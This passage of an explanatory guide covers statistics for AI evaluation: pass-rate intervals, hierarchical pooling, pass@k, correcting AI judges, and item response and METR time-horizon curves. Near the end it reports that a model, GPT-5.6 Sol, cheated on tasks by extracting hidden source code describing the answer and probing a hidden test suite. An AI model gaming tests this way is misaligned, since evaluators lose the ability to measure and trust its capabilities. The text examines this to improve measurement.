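The standard deviation is 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 72%. It excludes the observed score of 90%, while the Wilson interval for the same data runs from 74.4% to 96.5%.

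This happens because independent uniform priors on 30 pass rates imply a very narrow prior on their average. A uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, so the average of 30 independent uniform pass rates has a standard deviation of √(1/360), or 5.3 points, around 50%. Before seeing any results, this evaluator is 95% sure that the average lies between 40% and 60%. The evaluator chose flat priors to avoid making assumptions, but they almost rule out a good model, since the prior probability of an average above 90% is less than one in a billion billion.

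Adding items makes the problem worse. With 2,700 passes in 3,000 items, the estimate is still 63.3%, but the interval narrows to 62.5% to 64.2%. Each new item adds another unknown, which breaks a condition for the posterior to settle on the true value. Adding runs helps because the prior counts as only two extra runs per item. With a score of 90%, the estimate rises to 80% with six runs per item and 89% with 80. The interval can still exclude the true pass rate. If the model always passes 27 of 30 items and always fails the rest, the bank pass rate is exactly 90%, but 80 runs per item give an interval from 88.6% to 89.5%.

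Hariri and colleagues give formulas for converting back to the ordinary average. With one run, you subtract 1/3 from the estimate and multiply by 3, which turns 63.3% back into 90%. Multiplying the standard deviation by 3 gives 12.9 points, for an interval of 65% to 115%. The centre is now right, but the upper limit is impossible, and Hariri and colleagues criticise intervals based on the central limit theorem for the same fault. The converted interval is also wider than the data require. With one run per item, the formula gives the same standard deviation for every score, so a model that passes 15 of 30 items gets the same uncertainty as one that passes all 30.

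### What the convergence results test

The conversion formula also shows that, for a given number of runs, the Bayesian estimate is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the plain average. It therefore ranks models in the same order as the average if every model has the same number of runs, as Hariri and colleagues prove. With unequal runs, the order can change. If one model scores 90% with one run per question and another scores 80% with six, their Bayesian estimates are 63% and 72.5%, so the second model ranks higher.

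One study tested rankings on problems from four mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. It ran each model 80 times on every problem and took the resulting order of the models as correct. It then resampled the runs to measure how many a method needed before its ranking matched that order and stayed the same.

With 11 models, the ranking from the Bayesian estimate took an average of 44 runs to settle on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO. The best version of pass@k, which measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025, the rankings often failed to settle within 80 runs. With 20 models, the order was still changing at the end in some examples on all four sets.

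These results are good evidence that a leaderboard based on one or two runs of 30 problems is unstable. They don't favor the Bayesian method over the plain average, since the two produce identical rankings. The comparison with pass@k is also uneven because the reference ranking is based on averages over 80 runs. Pass@k measures something else, so its ranking could differ from the reference even with unlimited runs.

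The paper's simulations with known pass rates have the same limitation, but they show how many runs it takes to rank two models with similar pass rates. For two simulated models with pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on the same 30 questions, 80 runs per question gave the right order 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 200 runs per question, or 6,000 answers from each model.

Hariri and colleagues also replaced the flat priors with results from an earlier version of each simulated model. A few old runs per question improved the ranking when the new version had few runs. With 16 old runs per question, the ranking was worse than with flat priors once the new version had more data.

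### Letting items share a distribution

A hierarchical model also gives every item its own pass rate, but it draws these rates from a common distribution that it estimates from the results. One version is the Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution that Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped questions, where θ is now the population pass rate and d controls how much items differ. The evaluator puts a prior on θ and d, so a pass on one item raises the expected pass rate on the others, which does not happen with separate flat priors.

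The repair works fully for 27 passes in 30 single runs. The average of p(i) is θ, so a single run on a new item passes with probability θ whatever the value of d. The likelihood is therefore the same as in the simplest binomial model, and a uniform prior on θ gives the same interval as before, 74.2% to 96.4%.

With several runs per item, the results also help estimate d. In this model, d equals V(runs)/V(items), which is about 0.55 for the table of 12 items, so the common distribution has about as much weight as half a run on each item. An item with six passes in six runs gets an estimated pass rate of 96%, and an item with no passes in six runs gets 4%. Separate uniform priors would give 87.5% and 12.5%, because each has the weight of two runs regardless of how much the items appear to differ.

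### Partial pooling with three task groups

The same approach works for groups of items. Suppose a model attempts ten coding, ten web-search and ten data-analysis tasks, once each, and passes 9, 7 and 5 respectively. An evaluator could report the three scores separately, which leaves each one noisy, or pool them and report 70% for all three, which hides any real differences. Partial pooling, the shrinkage applied earlier to six models' scores, is a compromise between the two.

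The first step is to measure how much the group scores vary. They are 90%, 70% and 50%, with a mean of 70% and a variance of (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.040.

The second step is to estimate how much of that variance is noise. The estimated noise variance of a score s from ten tasks is s(1 − s)/9. This gives 0.010, 0.023 and 0.028 for the three groups, with an average of 0.020.

The third step is to estimate the variance of the true group rates by subtraction: 0.040 − 0.020 = 0.020, which gives a standard deviation of 14 points. Real differences therefore account for about half (49%) of the observed variance.

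The last step is to move each score towards the mean, keeping 49% of its distance from 70%.

| Group | Separate score | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Web search | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Data analysis | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The common distribution has the same effect as adding about ten tasks with a 70% pass rate to each group. The estimate for a group with 40 tasks of its own would keep 79% of the distance between the group's observed pass rate and the mean, while the estimate for a group with two tasks would keep 16%.

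Partial pooling reduces the typical error of a group's estimate from 14 points to 10, provided the groups come from such a distribution and the estimates of its mean and spread are right. Without pooling, an evaluator would need about twice as many tasks per group to get the same error. The gain is largest when an evaluation has many small groups, such as the smallest FrontierMath categories.

### When pooling misleads

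Three groups are too few to estimate the spread between groups. A chi-squared test on 9, 7 and 5 passes gives a p-value of 0.15, so the true rates could easily be equal. If the model had instead passed 8, 7 and 6 tasks, the observed variance would have been smaller than the expected noise, and subtracting the noise would have given a negative number. Most software replaces a negative variance with zero, which would make all three estimated pass rates exactly 70%, even though 30 tasks are too few to show that the rates are equal.

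A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the spread and averages over its plausible values, so it never has to fix the spread at zero. But with three groups, that prior largely determines the answer. The next table shows the estimates for the original scores under different assumed spreads.

| Assumed standard deviation between groups | Coding | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70% | 70% |
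| 5 points | 72% | 68% |
| 14 points | 80% | 60% |
| 30 points | 86% | 54% |

An evaluator with so few groups should report the estimates under at least two priors on the spread. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the data can't support it on their own.

An atypical group is a more serious problem for safety evaluations. Suppose a model attempts 20 groups of ten dangerous tasks. It passes one task in each of 19 groups and eight tasks in the last. The average score is 13.5%, and the steps above give a weight of 58% to each group's own score, so the estimate for the last group falls from 80% to 52%. Using only that group's data and a uniform prior, the probability that the model's pass rate in the group is above one half is 97%. After pooling, that probability is about 50%.

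Adding more ordinary groups would pull the unusual group's estimate down further, even if they tested a different skill. The pull comes from assuming one bell-shaped or similarly smooth distribution for all the groups. A distribution with heavier tails allows for occasional outliers, so it pulls the estimate down less. Evaluators can also model the unusual group separately. Whichever model they use, they should report each group's own score beside the pooled estimate. Pooling may still reduce the average error across all 20 groups, but a developer looking for a dangerous capability cares most about the highest pass rate.

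### Mixed models and the guidance from NIST

Government evaluators have begun to recommend hierarchical models. In 2025, the UK's AISI released HiBayES, a framework and software package for fitting Bayesian hierarchical models to evaluation results, including those with few data points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for hierarchical models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

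The report uses generalized linear mixed models. A simple version predicts the log-odds that a model passes an item:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability of the model − difficulty of the item.

The item difficulties come from a common distribution, usually normal, whose spread the analyst estimates. This is partial pooling on the log-odds scale, and either Bayesian or frequentist software can fit the model.

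NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, uses "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" as its terms for the bank and population pass rates. The researchers applied their methods to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that a simple standard error, based on the spread of scores across questions, made intervals for the bank pass rate much wider than necessary. The same interval was valid for the population pass rate. More runs per question narrowed it, and the mixed model narrowed it further. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in their bank pass rates but not in their population pass rates.

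The mixed model gets its extra precision from extra assumptions. NIST reports that, on both real and simulated data, well-specified mixed models gave estimates close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. If the assumptions fail, those narrower intervals may be wrong. An easy first step is to compare the mixed model's estimate with the simple average. An evaluator can then test some of the assumptions with posterior predictive checks.

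Separating run-to-run variance from between-question variance can be useful even when it hardly changes the pass rate. The NIST researchers looked at two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems varied less from run to run and more between questions. A user who could retry a failed question would therefore gain more on the logic problems, although the average score is about the same.

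The difficulty estimates can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

### Pass@k and the spread between items

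Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over items. If an item has pass rate p(i), all k runs fail with probability (1 − p(i))^k, so

pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − p(i))^k].

It suits tasks where a failed attempt does little harm and a reliable checker can pick out the successes, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

Two models with the same pass rate can have very different pass@k. If a model has a 50% chance of passing every item, pass@10 is 99.9%, because ten runs almost always include a success. If it always passes half the items and always fails the other half, pass@10 is 50%. If its pass rates across items follow Wang's Beta distribution for a model that scores 50%, pass@10 is 82%. One run per item can't distinguish these cases, because it gives no information about how much the pass rate varies between items.

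An evaluator with K runs per item, of which c pass, can estimate pass@k for that item as

1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. Putting the observed rate c/K into the first formula would underestimate pass@k on average. In the 12-item table, an item with two passes in six runs has an estimated pass@3 of 1 − 4/20 = 80%. The average over all 12 items is 64%. If every item had a pass rate of 50%, pass@3 would be 87.5%, but four items had no passes in six runs, so their estimates are zero for every k. The standard error for the wider population of items, calculated in the usual way from the spread of the 12 item estimates, is 14 percentage points.

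Which of two models ranks higher can depend on k. Wang gives the example of a model that passes every question 10% of the time and another that always passes half the questions and never passes the rest. The second model has the higher pass rate, 50% against 10%, but the first has a higher pass@k from k = 7 onwards, and it approaches 100% while the other stays at 50%. The second model is the better choice for someone who gets one attempt, and the first is better for someone with a checker and a budget for many attempts. Hariri and colleagues object to pass@k mainly because it is noisy when k is close to the number of runs, which is a reason to collect more runs if pass@k is the estimand.

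In a safety evaluation, a "success" may be a harmful answer, and k is the number of times a user tries. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran identical safety prompts 100 times each and counted unsafe or unacceptable answers as failures. The failure rate was about 5.5% at a temperature of 0 and 7.6% at a temperature of 1. Broadwater argues that evaluations with three or fewer runs per prompt hide this kind of risk. One run at each of many prompts would estimate the average failure rate without bias, but would not show how failures are distributed across prompts. If every prompt fails 5.5% of the time, a user who tries one prompt 20 times has a 68% chance of at least one failure. If 5.5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the chance for a randomly chosen prompt is still 5.5% after 20 attempts.

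## When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far have treated every recorded pass or failure as correct, but the grader may be a program with a bug, a tired person or an AI model that misreads the answer. AI graders, usually called judges, are popular because they can check thousands of outputs that people would need weeks to read. However, the share of outputs a judge marks as failures can be far from the true share. The problem is worst when failures are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real failures.

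### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 outputs and flags 300 of them, or 3%, as harmful. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of true non-failures that it clears. If f is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f).

The first term is the failures the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

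f = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the true failure rate is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Roughly 114 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful. The judge catches 102 of these, and its other 198 flags are false alarms.

An evaluator who trusted the judge would report a failure rate of 3%, with a Wilson interval from 2.7% to 3.4%. With 100,000 outputs and the same flagged rate, the interval would narrow to between 2.9% and 3.1%, but it would still surround the wrong number. A Beta posterior would also converge on the flagged rate.

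The correction is only as accurate as the figures used for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity is 97%, false alarms explain all the flags and the estimated failure rate is zero. If it is 99%, the estimate is 2.2%. An evaluator who knows just that specificity lies between 97% and 99% can only place the failure rate between 0% and 2.2%, however many outputs the judge grades. Sensitivity matters much less here, since varying it from 80% to 100% moves the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.0%.

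### Uncertainty from the calibration set

Evaluators usually measure a judge's accuracy on a calibration set, a collection of outputs that people have already labelled. Suppose the judge flagged 45 of 50 known failures and cleared 490 of 500 known non-failures. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[Var(flagged rate) + f² × Var(sensitivity) + (1 − f)² × Var(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

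This gives a standard error of 0.73 percentage points and an interval from −0.3% to 2.6%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 92% of the variance. Grading unlimited additional outputs would reduce the standard error only to 0.71 points, but checking the judge on 5,000 known non-failures instead of 500 would reduce it to 0.30.

The estimate itself can also be negative. If the judge had flagged only 1.5% of the outputs, fewer than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula would give −0.6%. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but this zero doesn't show that the model never fails.

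### Priors on the judge's accuracy

A Bayesian can put priors on the failure rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, and update all three together. With uniform priors and the calibration set above, the posterior for the failure rate has a median of 1.1% and a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.3%. The interval can't include negative rates. If the judge had flagged 1.5% of the outputs, the median would be about 0.2%, and the interval would run from nearly zero to about 0.9%.

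The flagged rate is one number and the model has three unknowns, so many combinations of failure rate and accuracy fit the judge's results equally well. Unlike in the simple binomial model, the prior still matters however many outputs the judge grades. For example, a Beta(990, 10) prior on specificity is equivalent to having checked the judge on 1,000 non-failures and found 10 false alarms. With this prior, the estimated failure rate rises from 1.1% to 1.9%, and grading another million outputs would hardly change it. The prior is reasonable only if those 1,000 checks really happened on similar outputs.

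### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a small random sample of the same outputs, and the estimate is

human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

The original version sets the weight λ to 1, so the estimate is the judge's overall rate plus its average error on the sample. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

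Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 outputs and find 6 failures. The judge flags 5 of these 6 and also 11 harmless outputs, so it flags 3.2% of the sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.2% + 3.0% − 3.2% = 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.71 points. The human labels alone give 1.2% with a standard error of 0.49 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. PPI++ sets λ to about 0.30, which gives 1.1% with a standard error of 0.42 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 30% more of them.

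| Treatment | Human labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | none | 3.0% | 2.7% to 3.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50 failures, 500 non-failures | 1.1% | −0.3% to 2.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 50 failures, 500 non-failures | 1.1% | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| Human labels only | 500 random outputs | 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.2% |
| PPI++ | 500 random outputs | 1.1% | 0.3% to 2.0% |

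The last two intervals use a normal approximation, which is rough with only six failures.

Prediction-powered inference is also valid only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the estimate is about, the same judge grades the labelled and unlabelled outputs in the same way, and the human labels are correct. If people instead choose which outputs to check, for instance by reading more of the flagged ones, each correction needs a weight based on the probability of choosing that output. *CELEUS* (2026) uses such weights to combine predicted scores with a limited number of real evaluations.

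### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It converts the limit into a flagged rate with the equation above, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in both the judge's results and the calibration set. The test certifies a model only if its flagged rate is below this lowered cutoff.

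In the running example, a 2% limit on the failure rate corresponds to a flagged rate of 3.76%. Allowing for uncertainty at the 5% level lowers the cutoff to 2.7%, so a model with 3% of its outputs flagged fails the test. If the evaluator knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the cutoff would be 3.4% and the model would pass.

Feng and colleagues compared their test with three alternatives: a test using only the human labels, prediction-powered inference, and an ideal version of their own test in which the judge's accuracy is known. In the main simulations, they used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They also ran the tests on two sets of online comments classified by small language models, and on a set of chatbot answers with human safety labels. All the methods kept the rate of false certificates at about 5% or less. When the judge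 was good, the judge-based test certified more of the safe models than human labels alone did, but this advantage disappeared when the judge flagged half of all non-failures. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the judge-based test, though not as well as the ideal version.

One likely reason is that the judge-based test uses the human labels only to measure the judge. It ignores what they show directly about the failure rate, which prediction-powered inference uses. This loss is severe when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test beats human labels alone, given a randomly drawn calibration set and plenty of judge results. For a limit close to the true rate f, it becomes

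(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² > [f × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − f) × specificity × (1 − specificity)] / [f × (1 − f)].

With a failure rate of 1.1%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 1.8, so the judge doesn't help. To help, it would need a specificity above about 99.2%. With a failure rate of 30%, the right side falls to 0.19, and the same judge helps as much as quadrupling the number of human labels.

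Small calibration sets can also mislead. Feng and colleagues print four sets of 25 labelled comments from one experiment, in which the true error rate was 41%. The judge's estimated specificity was 47%, 100%, 84% and 92% across the sets, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives corrected estimates of the error rate of −17%, 44%, 41% and 39%. With the first set, the judge-based test wrongly certified that the error rate was below 30%. The researchers chose these sets to illustrate how the tests can disagree, so the sets don't show how often such errors occur.

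According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false certificates in finite samples, but the theorem allows an excess that shrinks only as the samples grow. The researchers acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures or extremely small calibration sets. Exact binomial limits for the judge's accuracy would be safer in those cases.

They also tried restricting the accuracy estimates to a range the evaluator believes in advance, such as a sensitivity of at least 50%. This helped most with fewer than 50 human labels. But like a confident prior, the range can be wrong, and if the true accuracy is outside it, the test may certify unsafe models too often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses similar constraints in a maximum-likelihood estimate that combines a few human labels with many judge labels, so its estimate has the same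 weakness.

### Disagreement between judges

Evaluators often use one judge with one prompt and calculate the standard error as if any other judge would have given the same verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in applications to safety and political ideology, these standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt.

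The safety data were 141 answers from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful content. Three AI judges rated each answer, using five versions of the grading prompt and repeating each rating eight times. About 94% of ratings were "safe", and disagreements were concentrated in borderline cases. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

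In simplified form, the variance of the average score is

Var = V(items)/N + V(judges)/M,

where N is the number of items and M the number of judges. Adding items doesn't reduce the second term. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and repeating every rating eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

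Messing checked coverage with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but only 78% with 2,000, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around that judge's own average. The test used the average over three judges and five prompts as the true value, so the 78% reflects disagreement between configurations, not error against human votes. Averaging also improved agreement with the votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers on a five-point scale.

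If all the judges miss the same kind of harmful answer, the variance between them is small, but their average is still wrong. Messing distinguishes agreement between judges from correctness, and leaves correctness to comparisons with human labels. Three judges are also too few to estimate how much judges in general differ. If the goal is to estimate the score from one fixed panel, the corrected interval is too wide, with coverage of 99% to 100% in simulations.

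### When accuracy changes from one model to the next

A correction can fail even with a large calibration set if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 1.1%, but the second writes longer answers that confuse the judge, so the judge's specificity is 98% for the first and 97% for the second. The judge flags 3.0% of the first model's outputs and 4.0% of the second's. With 10,000 outputs from each, the difference between these rates is 3.8 standard errors, and an evaluator would conclude the second model is less safe. If the evaluator corrected the second model's rate using the first model's calibration, the estimated failure rate would be 2.3%, about twice the true value.

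If the same pass-or-fail judge rates a model before and after fine-tuning, and its biases stay the same, it gets the direction of the change right but understates its size. Kaplan argues that such biases cancel, but only the false-alarm rate does. The flagged rate changes by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true change, so a real rise of 10 points would look like 8.8 points with the judge in the running example. One of Kaplan's classifiers flags only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the paper treats its rates of harmful advice as underestimates. With that sensitivity and no false alarms, a rise of 10 points would look like 7.7. If fine-tuning also changes the style of the answers, even the direction may be wrong.

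A similar problem arises when the calibration outputs differ from the test outputs. Evaluators often need to seek out known failures for calibration, because at a failure rate of 1.1%, a random sample of 500 outputs contains only about six failures. The judge may catch blatant failures from an older model more easily than subtle failures from a new one, and the estimated sensitivity will then be too high. A wider calibration interval or a uniform prior on accuracy does not account for this, because both assume that the judge is equally accurate on the two sets.

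The safest remedy is to draw a fresh random sample of each model's own test outputs and have people label them, preferably without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge graded them. Prediction-powered inference then corrects each model's pass rate separately, even if the judge's accuracy differs between models. With few human labels the intervals will be wide, and evaluators who can't collect more should report the corrected rate for several plausible values of specificity.

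## Ability and difficulty curves with the wrong shape

A pass rate measures how often a model passes items as difficult as those in the evaluation. To predict its success on easier or harder items, evaluators fit a curve that links difficulty to the probability of passing. The curve also lets them compare models that attempted different items. Its shape is an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, prediction errors are usually largest for very easy and very hard items. More results from items of medium difficulty won't correct those errors.

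### Item response models

Item response models come from educational testing. The simplest is the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, which is the equation in the NIST report. It sets the log-odds of a pass equal to the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. An AI model passes an item half the time if the two are equal, 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time if it is two units higher. The pass probability plotted against ability is an S-shaped logistic curve. It depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so analysts choose where to put zero on the scale, usually at the average ability.

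The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which sets how steep an item's curve is:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

Weak models almost always fail an item with high discrimination, and strong models almost always pass it. If an item's discrimination is near zero, weak and strong models pass it about equally often.

Suppose results from earlier models have shown that three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. A new model passes the two easier items and fails the hardest. Its maximum-likelihood ability is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the observed two. That ability is 0.80, which gives the model chances of 86%, 69% and 45% on the three items. For items the model never attempted, the equation predicts a 94% chance of success at a difficulty of −2 and 23% at a difficulty of 2. If the item of difficulty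 2 had a discrimination of 2, the prediction for it would be 8%.

Three answers are too few to estimate ability precisely. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), or 1.3 units, so the 95% interval for ability runs from −1.8 to 3.4. The model's chance on the item of difficulty 2 could be anywhere from 2% to 80%, even if the difficulties and the shape of the curve are right.

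Ability is also a different estimand from the pass rate. In the two-parameter model, passes on items with high discrimination count for more, so two AI models with equal pass rates can have different abilities. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, ranked more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks by ability and by raw score. Between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places between the two rankings, though ten places is a small move in a list that long.

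### When a model passes everything

If the new model passes all three items, the likelihood keeps rising as ability increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The frequentist 95% interval still has a lower limit of −0.78, the ability at which the chance of three passes is 2.5%, but it has no upper limit.

A Bayesian gets a finite answer, but it comes largely from the prior. The table shows the results for normal priors centred on zero.

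| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean ability | Chance of passing an item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 91% |

Three passes make low abilities implausible but don't rule out high ones. Passing more items of the same difficulty would raise the lower limit, but only items hard enough for the model to fail would provide an upper limit.

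Li and colleagues use two estimators that stay finite after a perfect record. One is Thomas Warm's weighted likelihood, which corrects for bias and gives an ability of 2.3 for the three passes. In the one- and two-parameter models, Warm's estimate is the peak of the posterior under a Jeffreys prior, so it also depends on a prior. The other estimator is the posterior mean, which they use for short records because they find weighted likelihood unstable when early answers are all right or all wrong.

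Items have the same problem, because an item that every model passes has a maximum-likelihood difficulty of minus infinity. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, therefore removed the 1,685 items (8% of their collection) on which all the generative models gave the same answer. They also restricted the difficulty of the rest to between −2 and 2. These are practical ways to make a fit converge, but a pass rate for the whole bank has to include the removed items.

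### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known use of such a curve. METR measures difficulty by the time t that a skilled person needs for a task, so it doesn't have to estimate difficulty from the AI models' own results. Its equation is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β × (ln h − ln t).

Each AI model has its own slope β here, unlike discrimination in the two-parameter model, which varies by item. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the AI model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

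In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a slope of about 0.6. The curve predicts 37% success on tasks that take a person 30 hours and 22% on tasks that take 100 hours. METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the 100-hour prediction is an extrapolation.

Small choices in the fit therefore have large effects. Until March 3, METR's software subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty acts as a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on tasks of any length. For strong models, the shallow curves crossed 50% at task lengths that were too long. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier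 models less.

### How easy tasks change the estimate for hard ones

Strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, perhaps because a task is faulty or the model makes a careless mistake. The logistic curve gives such failures a very low probability. One failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. These failures therefore make the best-fitting curve shallower, and a shallower curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks.

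METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A slope of 1 roughly reproduces the new figures. The table compares the two curves.

| Human time for the task | 12-hour horizon, slope 0.6 | 9-hour horizon, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
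| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 8% |

The curves differ by three percentage points at 8 hours, but at 100 hours one predicts almost three times as many successes as the other. The 99% horizon, the human time at which success reaches 99%, is 20 seconds on the shallow curve and more than 5 minutes on the steep one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would be very sensitive to methodological choices and broken tasks.

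METR tried several other shapes. One version capped success at 99.5% to allow for careless mistakes on easy tasks. Another gave all AI models the same slope, and others used curves with thicker tails or no fixed formula. Across these versions, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of the reasonable changes reduced the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%.

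### Which uncertainties the published intervals include

METR calculates its intervals with a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The intervals therefore account for clusters of similar tasks as well as random variation between attempts. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours because, as Lee explains, the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which made its ability hard to bound from above. Resampling can also leave out the few long tasks that a model failed, and the remaining data then put almost no upper limit on the fitted horizon.

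Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated in February, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The bootstrap keeps the logistic shape and the human times fixed in every sample. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true task length, and that 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, so these errors tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

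To estimate the size of this effect, METR added artificial errors to the task times, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6 hours. The extrapolation is fragile, because doubling the existing error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

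Cheating caused a much larger problem for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

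| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Excluding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the remaining results barely limited the horizon from above. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval for the usual rule contains neither of the other estimates, because the bootstrap treats the scores as correct when it resamples them. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

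The next table compares the uncertainties.

| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks from the same kind of population | yes | often a factor of two either way |
| Variation between runs | yes | part of the same interval |
| Shape of the curve | no | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Errors in human task times | no | perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, but very uncertain |
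| Treatment of cheating | no | 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Kinds of work missing from the suite | no | unknown |

METR considers the choice of tasks generally the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, and most of its alternative analyses gave results inside the existing intervals. These results are somewhat reassuring about the curve, but not for a model that cheats often or for different kinds of work. METR's November update included tasks that required more judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. A single ability estimated from coding tasks would not predict that result.

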